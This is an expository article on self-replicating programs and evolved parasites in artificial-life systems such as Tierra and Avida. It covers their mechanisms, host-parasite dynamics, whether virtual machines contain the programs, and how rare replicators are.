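# Spontaneous replicators and parasites in artificial life experiments

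## What replicators and parasites are, and how a program can copy itself

A replicator, or self-replicator, is a program that makes working copies of itself when it runs. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds and studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, have experimented with self-copying patterns and programs since the 1950s, mostly to learn how evolution begins and where it leads. In some experiments, programs that copy themselves appeared in a memory that held only random code. In others, the experimenter wrote the first copier by hand, and its descendants came to include parasites, which multiply by running their neighbours' copying code. Nobody wrote the parasites or the copiers that arose from random code, so the work also interests readers outside biology who want to know whether a large computing system could come to contain programs that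 compete for its resources and that its owners never intended.

Every such experiment runs on a *substrate*, meaning the programming language, the rules for reading and writing memory, and the rules that determine which program runs and when. The programs that share one memory, or that the simulator brings together at random, form a *soup*. Whether a string of symbols is a replicator depends on the substrate, because the same string may copy itself in one language and do nothing in another.

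### Copying one's own code

The simplest method is for a program to treat its own instructions as data. On most of the simulated computers in this field, instructions and data sit in the same memory, so a program can read the cell that holds one of its own instructions just as it would read a number. It has to establish where it begins and ends, obtain some space, and run a loop that moves one instruction at a time:

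```
BEGIN
    start = address of BEGIN
    stop  = first address after END
    size  = stop - start
NEXT:
    child = address of a free block of that size
    call COPY
    start a processor at child
    go to NEXT
COPY:
    for i = 0, 1, ..., size - 1:
        memory[child + i] = memory[start + i]
    return
END
```

Ray began his runs of Tierra, a simulated computer on which parasites later evolved, with a program that has this outline (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). Ray's program finds its two ends by searching memory for marker patterns made of do-nothing instructions. It measures itself once, then repeats the loop indefinitely. It copies everything between BEGIN and END into the child, including the measuring lines and the COPY routine, so the child can do whatever the parent did.

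Without the line that starts a processor at the child's address, the new block would never run. Some substrates have no such instruction because the simulator picks programs and runs them. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google experiment that used such a substrate and produced self-copying programs from random bytes. The programs are *tapes*, strings of fixed length, and the simulator joins two tapes end to end before running them. A program doesn't need to request memory because it writes into the neighbouring tape.

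A quine is something less than a replicator. It is a program that prints its own text, and in the Python language two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is both the template for the output and the text that Python inserts into that template at `%r`. This lets the program print its whole source code without reading its own memory. But the output is only text on a screen, and it doesn't run unless a person saves it to a file and starts it. A replicator must put a runnable copy where the substrate will execute it.

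Any language that can carry out every possible computation has quines, but it need not support replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves this for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. The paper constructs a cellular automaton that can run any computation but cannot sustain any non-trivial self-replication.

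John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. He started from a puzzle: a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus the apparatus to carry the description out, so it would seem that offspring must always be simpler than their parents. His answer, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, combines a constructor A, which builds whatever machine a description specifies, a copier B, which duplicates any description, and a controller C. Call the three together D, and write a description I<sub>D</sub> of D. When I<sub>D</sub> sits inside D, the controller has A build a new D from the description, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases the result. I<sub>D</sub> describes only D, not itself, so there is no infinite regress. The machine uses the description once as instructions and once as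 data to copy. Von Neumann added that the description could also cover an extra device F. A random change to that part of the description alters only the machine's by-product and leaves it able to reproduce, so offspring can inherit the change as a mutation.

Ray's program needs no separate description of itself, because it copies the same instructions that it runs. He compared his programs to the inhabitants of an "RNA world", a hypothesized early stage of life in which the same molecules carried genetic information and catalyzed chemical reactions.

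### What counts as copying oneself

Many things spread without replicating in any interesting sense, such as red dye diffusing through water, an example from Cotler and colleagues. In *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, Langton (1984) discussed a rule under which a single "on" cell soon becomes five. He argued that the rule, rather than the cell, did the copying. He required that the structure itself *primarily* direct the construction of its copy, since even molecules depend on the chemistry around them. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree. A program that copies itself using a built-in instruction for moving a whole block of memory relies more on its substrate than one that moves a byte at a time, but it is still reasonable to call both replicators.

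According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, Nils Aall Barricelli was the first to run experiments in self-reproduction and artificial evolution on a computer, in 1953 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He used a strip of squares, each either empty or occupied by a small whole number. Under his early rules, a number n reappeared n squares along at the next step. Barricelli found that nothing more complex developed, so he changed the rules to let a number reproduce only with the help of another number at a particular spot nearby. Groups of numbers then formed that could persist only together, and he listed spontaneous formation and parasitism among their properties. The copying of each number was still built into the rules, but the cooperating groups arose without design. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*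 (2026) contrasts this approach with those of von Neumann and Langton, who both engineered their replicators.

### Hosts, parasites and hyperparasites

If the COPY routine is deleted from the pseudocode above, the shortened program can still measure itself, find a free block and start a processor there, but its call to COPY finds no routine and the child never receives any code. The program cannot reproduce on its own. It can reproduce beside a complete replicator, on a substrate where a call may land in a neighbour's code. The call then reaches the neighbour's COPY routine, which copies the shortened program because the values of `start`, `child` and `size` belong to the processor that is running. The shortened program has become a *parasite*, a program that multiplies by using another's copying machinery and supplies none of its own. The program that owns the machinery is its *host*.

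This kind of parasite leaves the host's code intact. Ray found that his parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them, but they competed well because a shorter program takes fewer steps to copy. These parasites need a substrate that lets one program execute another's instructions. Tierra allowed this and only prevented programs from overwriting each other.

When a parasite calls another program's COPY routine, that program's instructions control the parasite's processor until the call ends. In Tierra, this allowed the rise of *hyperparasites*, programs that exploit parasites. In terms of the pseudocode, a hyperparasite's COPY routine resets `start` and `size` to the hyperparasite's own values and jumps to the hyperparasite's own loop instead of ending with `return`. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyperparasite. Ray (1996) described hyperparasites as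 capturing the processors of parasites and noted that their presence can eliminate parasites quickly. A Tierran hyperparasite can also replicate without a parasite.

### What evolution needs besides copying

A replicator that made perfect copies of itself in unlimited memory would not evolve. Evolution requires that copies sometimes differ from the original, that later copies inherit the differences, and that the copies compete for something scarce. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann excluded crystal growth from his study because a crystal makes more of itself but has no inheritable mutations. In *Self-Replication*, Sipper uses "replication" only for exact duplication and "reproduction" for copying with variation, though he notes that most authors use the two interchangeably.

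In Core War, programs compete in a shared memory, where they may copy themselves and try to make the opponent crash. Coding Horror's *Core War* traces the game to articles by A. K. Dewdney in *Scientific American* from 1984. Ray grouped Core War programs with computer viruses and worms, as things that replicate but are unlikely ever to evolve. He wrote that ordinary machine languages are brittle because virtually none of the possible programs work, so a random change almost always breaks a program. He designed Tierra's language to be more forgiving, and he had the simulator flip bits at random, especially during copying.

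Replicators compete for memory and processor time, which Ray treated as the counterparts of living space and energy. Suppose that two replicators start with one copy each and that every copy gets the same amount of processor time, but one kind needs 800 steps to reproduce and the other 400. After each copy has had 8,000 steps, the slower kind has doubled ten times, to 1,024 copies, and the faster kind twenty times, to about a million. No memory of fixed size could hold that growth for long, so the faster kind would soon crowd out the slower one without anyone scoring the programs or choosing winners. The experiments of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also had no explicit measure of fitness, and programs simply overwrote one another in a soup of constant size.

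### Emergence, takeover and parasitism

Three questions recur in these experiments, and the answers can differ within a single system: whether a replicator appears where there was none (*emergence*), whether it then spreads through most of the soup (*takeover*), and whether parasites evolve to live off replicators once they are common.

How an experiment starts determines which of these questions it can address. In a *seeded run*, the experimenter places a hand-written replicator in the soup. In an *unseeded run*, the soup starts with only random code. Tierra was seeded, so its parasites are evidence about what happens after replicators exist, but not about how often replicators arise. An unseeded run can in principle address all three questions, but if no replicator appears, it can address only how often they arise.

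The 2024 Google experiments show that a replicator's chance of emerging can differ greatly from its chance of taking over. In one of the languages that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, hand-written replicators often took over the soup, but none ever appeared from random code. In their main language, a single planted replicator took over in only 22% of runs lasting 128 *epochs*, an epoch being one round in which the simulator pairs up the programs and runs each pair. In the other runs, the replicator was presumably destroyed early or had not yet spread. For instance, the program joined on its left may overwrite it before it runs.

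Such a loss rate matters less if replicators keep arising. If each had an independent 22% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.78<sup>10</sup>, or about 92%. The independence is an assumption, and a replicator that arises by chance may spread better or worse than one that a person wrote. A lone replicator is hard to detect among many thousands of programs, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues relied mainly on statistics of the whole soup, which change sharply only when copies have become common. A soup in which replicators arise and die out can therefore look the same as one in which they never arise.

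Replicators and parasites can also matter outside the laboratory, in a world where one authority controls most of the computers. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy from outside or within. A world government could be one, and so could a superintelligent machine. Since a singleton can by definition hold off its rivals, replicators that arise unplanned in its own computers would be one of the few remaining sources of new competitors for its memory and processor time. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable if it could keep internal challenges from emerging, and a population of replicators that mutates and undergoes selection could become such a challenge without anyone intending it.

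## Parasites that evolved from a hand-written program in Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist by training, was more interested in watching evolution produce variety than in how life began. His *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how he skipped the origin of life by writing a working replicator himself, putting a single copy into a simulated memory, and studying what its descendants became. He named the simulator Tierra, Spanish for Earth.

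### The virtual machine

Tierra is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. In most of Ray's early work, its memory, called the soup, had room for about 60,000 instructions. Every program in the soup has its own simulated processor, with four registers (slots that each hold one number), a small stack for storing numbers temporarily, and a pointer to the next instruction.

Programs wait in a circular queue, and a routine called the *slicer* gives each one a short turn on the real processor. Ray could set the length of the turns. Equal turns favour short programs, while turns proportional to a program's length favour neither short nor long ones.

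A second routine, the *reaper*, kills programs once the soup is about 80% full. It starts at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so older ones tend to die first. A program moves up the queue when one of its instructions causes an error, and it can move down by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. The reaper frees a dead program's memory without erasing it, so the code stays in the soup until a living program writes over it.

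The simulator flips about one random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Copying errors alone affect roughly 3% to 8% of copies of an 80-instruction program. An instruction also occasionally gives the wrong result, such as adding two or nothing to a register instead of one.

The Tierran language has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction usually contains the numerical address of its target. Ray replaced addresses with pattern matching, an idea he took from molecules that find each other through complementary shapes. A Tierran jump is followed by what Ray called a *template*, a short run of do-nothing instructions of two kinds, 0 and 1. The simulator searches outward for the nearest template with the zeros and ones swapped, so a jump followed by 0 0 0 1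 goes to the nearest 1 1 1 0. Ray generally limited the search to 200 to 400 instructions, and a search that finds nothing counts as an error.

Ray also gave each program the equivalent of a cell membrane, because programs in simulations like Core War destroy each other on contact. A program could write only to its own block of memory and to a second block obtained for its child. But it could read and execute any other program's code, and a template search could continue past the edge of the program that started it, so a call could reach any matching routine within the search limit.

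### From the ancestor to the parasite

The replicator that Ray wrote, which he called the ancestor, is 80 instructions long, and he originally wrote it to debug the simulator. Forty-eight of its instructions do nothing except form templates. Numbered from 0, its parts are:

| Instructions | What they do |
|---|---|
| 0–22 | Mark the beginning with 1 1 1 1, find both ends of the program and calculate its length |
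| 23–38 | Obtain memory for a child, call the copy routine, start the child's processor, repeat |
| 40–74 | The copy routine, which begins with the template 1 1 0 0 |
| 75–78 | Mark the end with 1 1 1 0 |

Instructions 39 and 79 only separate neighbouring templates. The first replication, which includes the self-measurement, takes 839 steps, and later ones take 813. After about 400,000 steps, the soup holds about 375 copies and the reaper becomes active.

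A parasite can arise from the ancestor through one bit flip. Instruction 42 is the third symbol of the copy routine's template. If it changes from 0 to 1, the template becomes 1 1 1 0, which also marks the end of the program. When the mutant measures itself, it reaches this false end first and calculates a length of 45 instead of 80. It then obtains 45 cells for its child and fills them with instructions 0 to 44, so the child has the measuring code and the reproduction loop but no copy routine. The mutant has also lost its only 1 1 0 0 template, so it needs a neighbour's copy routine to make even this first short child.

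Ray named the child 0045aaa, with the number giving its length and "aaa" marking it as the first type of that length. It can reproduce only when its call instruction finds the 1 1 0 0 template of a neighbour, such as the ancestor, within the search limit. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour even on the laptop Ray used for most of the development. The laptop executed over 12 million Tierran instructions an hour.

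Ray wrote the ancestor by hand to copy itself and do nothing else, and parasitism evolved from it. No Tierran instruction has the purpose of using a neighbour, and Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types." His design nevertheless left parasitism one bit flip away, because he had put the ancestor's copying code in a routine that returns control to its caller and had let other programs call it. The result is good evidence that parasites can arise quickly where one program can call another's copying code, but not that they would arise under stricter memory rules.

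Ray also split the ancestor by hand into two partial programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, each lacking something the other had. Neither could replicate alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved in the soup.

### Resistant hosts, hyperparasites, groups and cheats

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated the soup for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray placed a single 45-instruction parasite between two copies of one of these programs. The parasite reproduced a little and soon disappeared. When he repeated the test with the ancestor as host, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely.

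Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions invaded the resistant hosts. It differed from the 45-instruction parasite only in that seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction types against the resistant host and none could invade, so length alone did not explain the success. At first he could say only that the parasite had evolved some way around the resistance. Ray's *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994) explains that parasites get around it by measuring themselves again before each replication. This suggests that resistant hosts left a wrong location or length in the parasite's registers, which a new measurement would correct.

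Some hosts evolved into hyperparasites. The one Ray described in most detail was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but 19 of those instructions were different. It let a parasite make one copy of itself and then took over the parasite's processor. After the hyperparasites drove out the parasites, the remaining programs in the soup were closely related to each other.

Programs that could reproduce only in groups then took over. One had 61 instructions, 24% fewer than the ancestor. After making a copy, it had to return to its beginning to measure itself again, but the template it searched for was at its end. If a similar program lay immediately before it in memory, the jump landed in that neighbour's tail, and execution ran off the neighbour's end into the beginning of the program that had jumped. Without such a neighbour, the program failed. Ray called these programs "social", though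 they cooperated only in this way.

Ray thought that group reproduction evolved because it helped programs become shorter. The group reproducers had cut their templates from four symbols to three, which left only eight possible patterns for marking places in their code. By using each other's templates, they could make some patterns serve two purposes.

Cheats, which Ray also called hyper-hyperparasites, exploited the groups in turn. One cheat, only 27 instructions long, sat between two group members and intercepted the jump that would have passed control from one to the other. It put its own location and length into the registers, then passed control to the next group member at a point after the measuring code, so that member copied the cheat.

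The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or about 17 hours at the speed of the larger computers Ray used for long runs. The sequence varied between runs. In his 1994 summary, Ray wrote that resistance arose in some runs and that hosts sometimes went on to become hyperparasites.

### How hosts and parasites regulate each other

Ray turned mutation off to study populations without further evolution. He also had to require that programs produce exact copies, because parasites copied so inaccurately that they moved pieces of code between genomes, which caused evolution even without mutation. He suspected that they did not distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code.

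When turns are equal, the 45-instruction parasite reproduces faster than the ancestor and its numbers rise. The parasites take up memory and the hosts become scarce, until most parasites have no host within the search limit. Their calls then fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. With fewer parasites in the soup, the hosts recover and the cycle starts again. Ray identified this with the cycles of the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard description of predators and prey:

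```
dH/dt = aH - bHP
dP/dt = cHP - mP
```

Here H is the number of hosts and P the number of parasites. Hosts grow at rate a and parasites die at rate m. The product HP represents how often the two meet, and b and c determine how much each meeting harms the hosts and benefits the parasites. In Tierra, a meeting corresponds to a parasite having a host within its search limit. The equations fit Tierra's hosts loosely, since the parasites harm them only through competition.

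Parasites also preserved variety among hosts, although Ray reports only one pair of runs testing this. He started a soup with twenty kinds of host, each of a different length, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, fifteen kinds of host survived along with the parasite. He compared this to ecological communities in which one "keystone" species keeps others from being crowded out.

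*A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) examined a longer contest, in which evolution ran for a billion instructions. Ray measured the variety of the soup as −Σ p log p, where p is each type's share of the population. The value is zero if there is only one type and rises as the population divides more evenly among many. It drifted upward over the run, apart from occasional sharp drops when one new type spread and displaced many others. Ten types reached at least 20% of the population, and nine of them were parasites. The most successful, a parasite of 23 instructions, reached 34%. The soup sometimes had no parasites, and the largest drops in variety came when they returned. Ray thought that a return often meant that parasites had found a way past the hosts' defences.

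### Shrinking programs and the end of novelty

With turns of equal length, Tierran programs shrank rapidly, at a speed that depended on the mutation rate. When mutation affected every program or every second program in each generation, the population often died out. The highest rate without this risk affected one program in four, and at that rate programs could shrink to between 22 and 30 instructions within 300 million executed instructions. The shortest replicator had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. It measured itself, copied itself in a single loop and jumped back to its beginning, with no separate copy routine.

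Each run reached a length below which its programs did not shrink, however long it continued. Ray later repeated the experiment in four versions of the Tierran language, with a starting program written for each:

| Language | Length of starting program | Shortest program in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (original) | 73 | 22–27 | 4 |
| Second | 94 | 54–60 | 8 |
| Third | 93 | 34–54 | 8 |
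| Fourth | 82 | 23–43 | 8 |

The original language generally reached its limit within 600 generations, and the others took about 350 to 2,000. Ray wrote that running the system longer did not seem to produce significant further evolution.

He first supposed that evolution had become stuck, with no small change left that would improve a program, but his later analysis complicated this. In the fourth language, the longer final programs were mostly more efficient. One with 43 instructions took 3.33 steps to copy each instruction, while programs with 23 instructions took about 5. The longer programs had evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. On each pass, a copying loop uses some steps to check whether it has finished and to jump back to its start, so copying two or three instructions per pass reduces the number of these extra steps per instruction.

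A run of fifteen billion instructions in the original language produced another program of this kind, which was 36 instructions long but reserved 72 cells of memory for itself. In that run, the length of a program's turn depended on the size of its memory block, so this program received twice as much processor time as it would have with a 36-cell block.

Parasites declined as programs shrank. In the runs Ray used to compare the languages, parasites generally died out by about halfway through. They lasted longer in the second and third languages, where programs shrank less, and they persisted throughout the billion-instruction run described above, which had a lower mutation rate. Ray concluded that parasitic relationships are harder to evolve once programs are very compact. A parasite's advantage is that it can omit the copying code its host carries, which saves little when the host has only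 22 instructions.

This may also explain why novelty levelled off. Ray argued that adaptation to other organisms, more than to the physical environment, drives evolution toward greater diversity. If so, a soup that loses its parasites loses most of the pressure to change, leaving the competition to copy faster. Ray had also argued that Tierra could produce any level of complexity, because instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation. But even if a complex program can be written, selection may never favour it.

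Programs sometimes grew instead of shrinking. When turns were proportional to length, programs stayed at 80 to 90 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped within one or two million to lengths of about 400 to 800. Ray never saw a population settle at lengths much outside that range, even in the longest of these runs, which lasted 2.86 billion instructions. Two populations died out soon after their most common programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suggested that such long programs could no longer copy themselves accurately. At his usual copying error rate, a program of 1,400 instructions would average 0.6 to 1.4 errors per copy.

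Programs of new lengths kept appearing in long runs. A run of 526 million instructions produced 366 new lengths, and one of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. But a program of a new length does not necessarily behave in a new way, and the parasites, hyperparasites, groups and cheats all appeared in runs of about a billion instructions.

### Whether a virtual machine contains them

Ray's most urgent reason for using a virtual machine was that programs evolving in a real machine's language might become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. A real processor never runs a Tierran program directly. The simulator reads each instruction and carries out its effect, so to the real computer the program is only data, no more dangerous than a word processor's text file. In his 1994 summary, Ray called the virtual computer "effectively a containment facility". He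 also thought that real machine languages might be too brittle for much evolution to occur in them, which would remove the danger.

The argument is strong for Tierra as Ray first built it. The 32 original instructions can rearrange numbers in registers, copy and execute code in the soup, and obtain memory there, but none can open a file or send a message over a network. Mutation can reorder these instructions but cannot add a new one, so evolution in the soup cannot give a program abilities that the simulator lacks. The argument does depend on the simulator having no faults, such as an unchecked address that would let a program write outside the soup.

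The protection also lasts only as long as people keep the programs inside Tierra. Ray hoped to improve practical software by putting working code into Tierran programs, letting it evolve, and translating the result back into real machine code. He also suggested building processors that would run Tierran instructions directly. Either step would remove the layer that makes the programs harmless. His later languages had input and output instructions, whose effects would depend on what the operator connected them to.

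By 1994 Ray was planning a "biodiversity reserve" for digital organisms that would use spare processor time on thousands of networked computers. The following year he wrote that people should treat freely evolving artificial entities as potentially dangerous to organic life and always confine them until their abilities were understood. He imagined evolving programs spreading across networks like the internet worm and adapting to attempts to stop them.

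Containment in this sense protects only what lies outside the soup. Ray lost nothing when parasites and hyperparasites spread inside it, because his programs had no job except to reproduce. On a computer meant for other work, such programs would take up memory and processor time even if they never left the virtual machine.

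## Protected memory, added parasites and a complete search for replicators in Avida

Tierra kept programs from overwriting each other but let them run each other's code, which its parasites depended on. Avida, which succeeded Tierra as the main platform for such experiments, normally prevents both. Chris Adami, then at the California Institute of Technology, began working with Tierra in 1992. He wanted programs to evolve solutions to mathematical problems, so he gave extra processor time to any program that, for example, output the sum of two of its inputs. This worked for simple tasks, but Tierra restricted what he could study. In the summer of 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to build a new system, as Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida*. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the system had to let experimenters focus on one aspect of living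 systems and turn off others that might confuse the question.

### A separate computer for each program

An Avida world is a grid of cells, each holding at most one program. Every program runs on its own simulated computer, with three registers, two stacks and a memory that at birth is exactly as long as the program. The memory is circular, so after the last instruction the processor continues with the first. As in Tierra, programs find places in their code by matching templates of do-nothing instructions, but each program searches only its own memory.

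Three of the standard language's 26 instructions are specific to reproduction. The instruction `h-alloc` adds blank memory to the end of the program. `h-copy` copies one instruction from the position of a pointer called the read head to the position of another called the write head, then moves both heads forward. `h-divide` cuts off the finished copy, which the simulator places in a cell and starts running. The program itself must get the two heads one program length apart, run `h-copy` enough times, and divide when the copy is complete.

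Programs can't damage each other's memory. In the default setup, a program dies only when the simulator puts a newborn into its cell. The newborn may go into a cell next to its parent's or into any cell in the world, depending on the experiment.

Programs also compete for processor time, which Avida measures in *updates*. During one update, the average program executes 30 instructions. Programs can earn a larger share by reading binary numbers from the environment and writing out the result of a logical operation on them. In the usual setup, nine operations earn a reward. NOT and NAND, the simplest, each double a program's speed, while EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal bit by bit, multiplies it by 32. Avida checks only the output, so any code that produces the right answer earns the reward. The reward takes effect when the program divides, and the offspring receives it too. Ofria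 and Wilke explain that if programs could speed up immediately, mutants that solved tasks but never reproduced might take all the processor time and stop the whole population from replicating.

In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown compared how long program types survived in Avida and Tierra and found that old types were relatively rarer in Tierra. They attributed this to Tierra's single reaper queue, which let a fast copier immediately displace programs anywhere in the soup. In their version of Avida, a newborn could replace only a program next to its parent on the grid, so an improvement spread gradually and the population stayed more varied.

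### Why Tierra's parasites did not reappear

Ofria and Wilke write that in most Avida experiments programs may not read or write each other's genomes, "so that Tierra-style parasites cannot form", though an experimenter can lift this restriction in the configuration files. The absence of such parasites from ordinary Avida runs is therefore not evidence that evolution rarely produces them.

Tierra's parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code, but a mutant that lost its copying code in Avida could not do this. It would search its own memory, find nothing and leave no offspring, and eventually a newborn would take its cell. Further mutations could not let it use a neighbour's code, because mutation can only rearrange the instructions in the language, and none of the standard 26 can access another program's code.

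This argument rests on Avida's rules rather than on an experiment that switched the restriction on and off. Private memory is enough to exclude parasites, but Avida differs from Tierra in another way that might have kept them rare without it. One `h-copy` instruction both copies and advances the pointers, and a complete replicator can be as short as eight instructions. A parasite would save very little by leaving out its copying code, as among Tierra's most compact programs, so parasites might not last even if programs could run each other's code.

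### Parasites that researchers added

Researchers who wanted parasites in Avida therefore had to write them. These parasites use an instruction called `inject` in place of `h-divide`. With `inject`, the offspring enters the memory of the program already living in a cell and runs on that program's processor instead of taking over the cell.

Unlike Tierra's parasites, these parasites carry their own copying code. They run on their hosts' processor time, which slows the hosts, or kills them if the parasites take all of it. In the terms used for Tierra, they are replicators that can run only inside another program. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* states that free-living programs cannot evolve into these parasites, and that the parasites cannot evolve into free-living programs. Experiments with them can show how parasites affect a population, but not how likely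 parasites are to arise.

Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, modelled infection on viruses that attack bacteria. These viruses attach to surface proteins that bacteria use to take in food, so the bacteria can't do without them. In Avida, a host has to perform at least one logic operation to obtain the resource it needs for reproduction, and a parasite can infect it only if the parasite performs at least one of the same operations. A host escapes by switching to an operation that the parasite cannot perform, but the parasite can then evolve that operation too.

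The experimenter sets the share of processor time that a parasite takes. When parasites took all of it, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in Lotka–Volterra cycles, as Ray had also seen. When they took half, both populations settled at steady levels. The main experiment set the share at 80%. After leaving out the runs in which parasites died out, Zaman and colleagues measured the variety of hosts with the formula Ray had used. Populations with parasites scored about 1.8 higher, which corresponds to roughly six times as many equally common types. When mutation stopped halfway through, the difference was still about 1.15, or three times as many types, so parasites also preserved existing variety. Ray had reported a similar effect in Tierra from a single pair of runs, and the 50 runs of each kind in Avida are much stronger evidence.

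*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether parasites also make their hosts more complex. The researchers evolved 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, for 500,000 updates each. All the hosts descended from a program that could perform only NOT and took about 63 updates to reproduce. In the runs with parasites, the researchers added 400 parasites after 2,000 updates. Every operation gave access to the same resource, so hosts gained nothing extra by performing a harder one.

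The researchers measured complexity as the smallest number of NAND steps needed for the hardest operation a host could perform, which ranges from one for NOT to five for EQU. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Complexity also rose a little without parasites, because the ancestor was already at the minimum and random change could only increase its descendants' complexity.

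Parasites had this effect even though a host needs only a different operation, not a harder one, to evade infection. The first new operation to evolve was nearly always NAND, which is as simple as NOT. Zaman and colleagues found that parasites did not abandon old operations, which would have let hosts keep returning to them. Individual parasites often performed four or five operations, while most hosts performed only one. A host that went back to an old operation was therefore still exposed to infection. It was safer with one that no host had used recently, which was usually harder.

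The researchers tested this explanation by changing what the parasites could do:

| Treatment | Parasites | Complexity of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| No parasites | None | Low |
| Coevolution | Evolved freely alongside hosts | Highest |
| Cured | Removed halfway through the run | Well below coevolution, but still above no parasites |
| Challenge | One mutant host against one mutant parasite, in turn, for 50 rounds | Same as no parasites |
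| Frozen | A fixed mixture, saved from halfway through a coevolution run | Between no parasites and coevolution |
| Replay | A changing mixture, recorded in an earlier run | Between no parasites and coevolution |

The challenge treatment is the most informative. Hosts and parasites still took turns defeating each other's defences, but only a single mutant was kept each round, so no varied population of parasites kept old operations dangerous for hosts. Complexity rose no more than it did without parasites. The frozen and replay treatments kept the variety but prevented the parasites from responding to the hosts they were infecting, and part of the parasites' effect on complexity disappeared.

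Parasites also changed how hosts responded to mutation. Zaman and colleagues tried every possible single-instruction change in the most common host from each run. Some changes switched a host from one operation to another without altering how many it performed, which can let it escape an infection in one step. These changes were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

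The result contrasts with Tierra, where programs generally shrank and parasites disappeared with them. In these Avida experiments, hosts could not escape by becoming simpler, because a host that performed no operation got no resource. The researchers chose that rule and the matching rule for infection, and the scale of complexity has only five levels. Rewards can move programs up the same scale without parasites. Ofria and Wilke describe an earlier experiment in which EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only EQU did. Parasites thus seem to have had much the same effect as a carefully graded set of rewards, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

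### How rare replicators are

Almost all Avida experiments have been seeded runs. LaBar, Adami and Hintze explain in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) that the designers assumed a random search would never find a replicator, so they wrote one. One of the standard ancestors has 15 instructions. With 26 choices for each, there are 26<sup>15</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, programs of that length. A thousand processors, each checking a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to test them all.

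The arithmetic is right, but it gives the time needed to find one particular program, when any replicator would do. LaBar and colleagues generated a billion random programs of each of three lengths and found 6 replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15, and 106 with 30. If 58 in a billion is typical, there are about 100 trillion replicators with 15 instructions, and a single processor testing a million programs a second would find one about every 17 seconds. The original pessimism may have been more reasonable in 1993, because the density of replicators depends on the language, which has changed since then.

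Many of these replicators copied themselves inexactly. Those with 15 or 30 instructions did so even with random mutation switched off, because their code skipped or repeated instructions. LaBar and colleagues counted a program as a replicator if its offspring could also reproduce, and called the inexact ones "proto-replicators". They let each replicator evolve in ten populations, and about 97% at least doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations. All 58 with 15 instructions evolved the ability to perform at least one logic operation in at least one population. The hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst, evolving this ability in only one of its ten populations.

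### All 209 billion programs of eight instructions

A random sample can't show how replicators are related to each other or whether shorter ones exist. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, therefore tested every possible program of eight instructions. There are 26<sup>8</sup> of them, or about 209 billion, and the only reliable way to tell whether one replicates is to run it. Of these, 914 replicated, or about one in 228 million. No program with five, six or seven instructions replicated.

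Each program ran alone on its own protected computer, so the count measures how common replicators are among random programs, not how often they would arise in a soup whose programs modify each other. In such a soup, a replicator could also form from pieces of several programs. The count depends heavily on the instructions Avida supplies. All 914 replicators contain `h-alloc`, `h-copy` and `h-divide`, and a language without such convenient instructions would probably need longer replicators.

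The limit of eight may come from the simulator and not from the language. LaBar and colleagues had remarked in 2015, before anyone had tested all the seven-instruction programs, that genomes in Avida cannot be shorter than eight. Ofria and Wilke describe an earlier version in which `h-divide` failed if either parent or offspring would have fewer than ten instructions. A rule of that kind would stop a seven-instruction program from reproducing even if its code were otherwise sound. One of the fastest replicators suggests that this is possible. Written with one letter per instruction, it is `wvvfgxgb`:

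```
w    h-alloc           add blank memory for the offspring
v    h-copy            copy one instruction, advance both heads
v    h-copy            copy the next one
f    if-label          decide whether to run the next instruction
g    mov-head          jump back to the beginning
x    h-divide          split off the offspring
g b  mov-head, nop-B   move the read head back to the beginning
```

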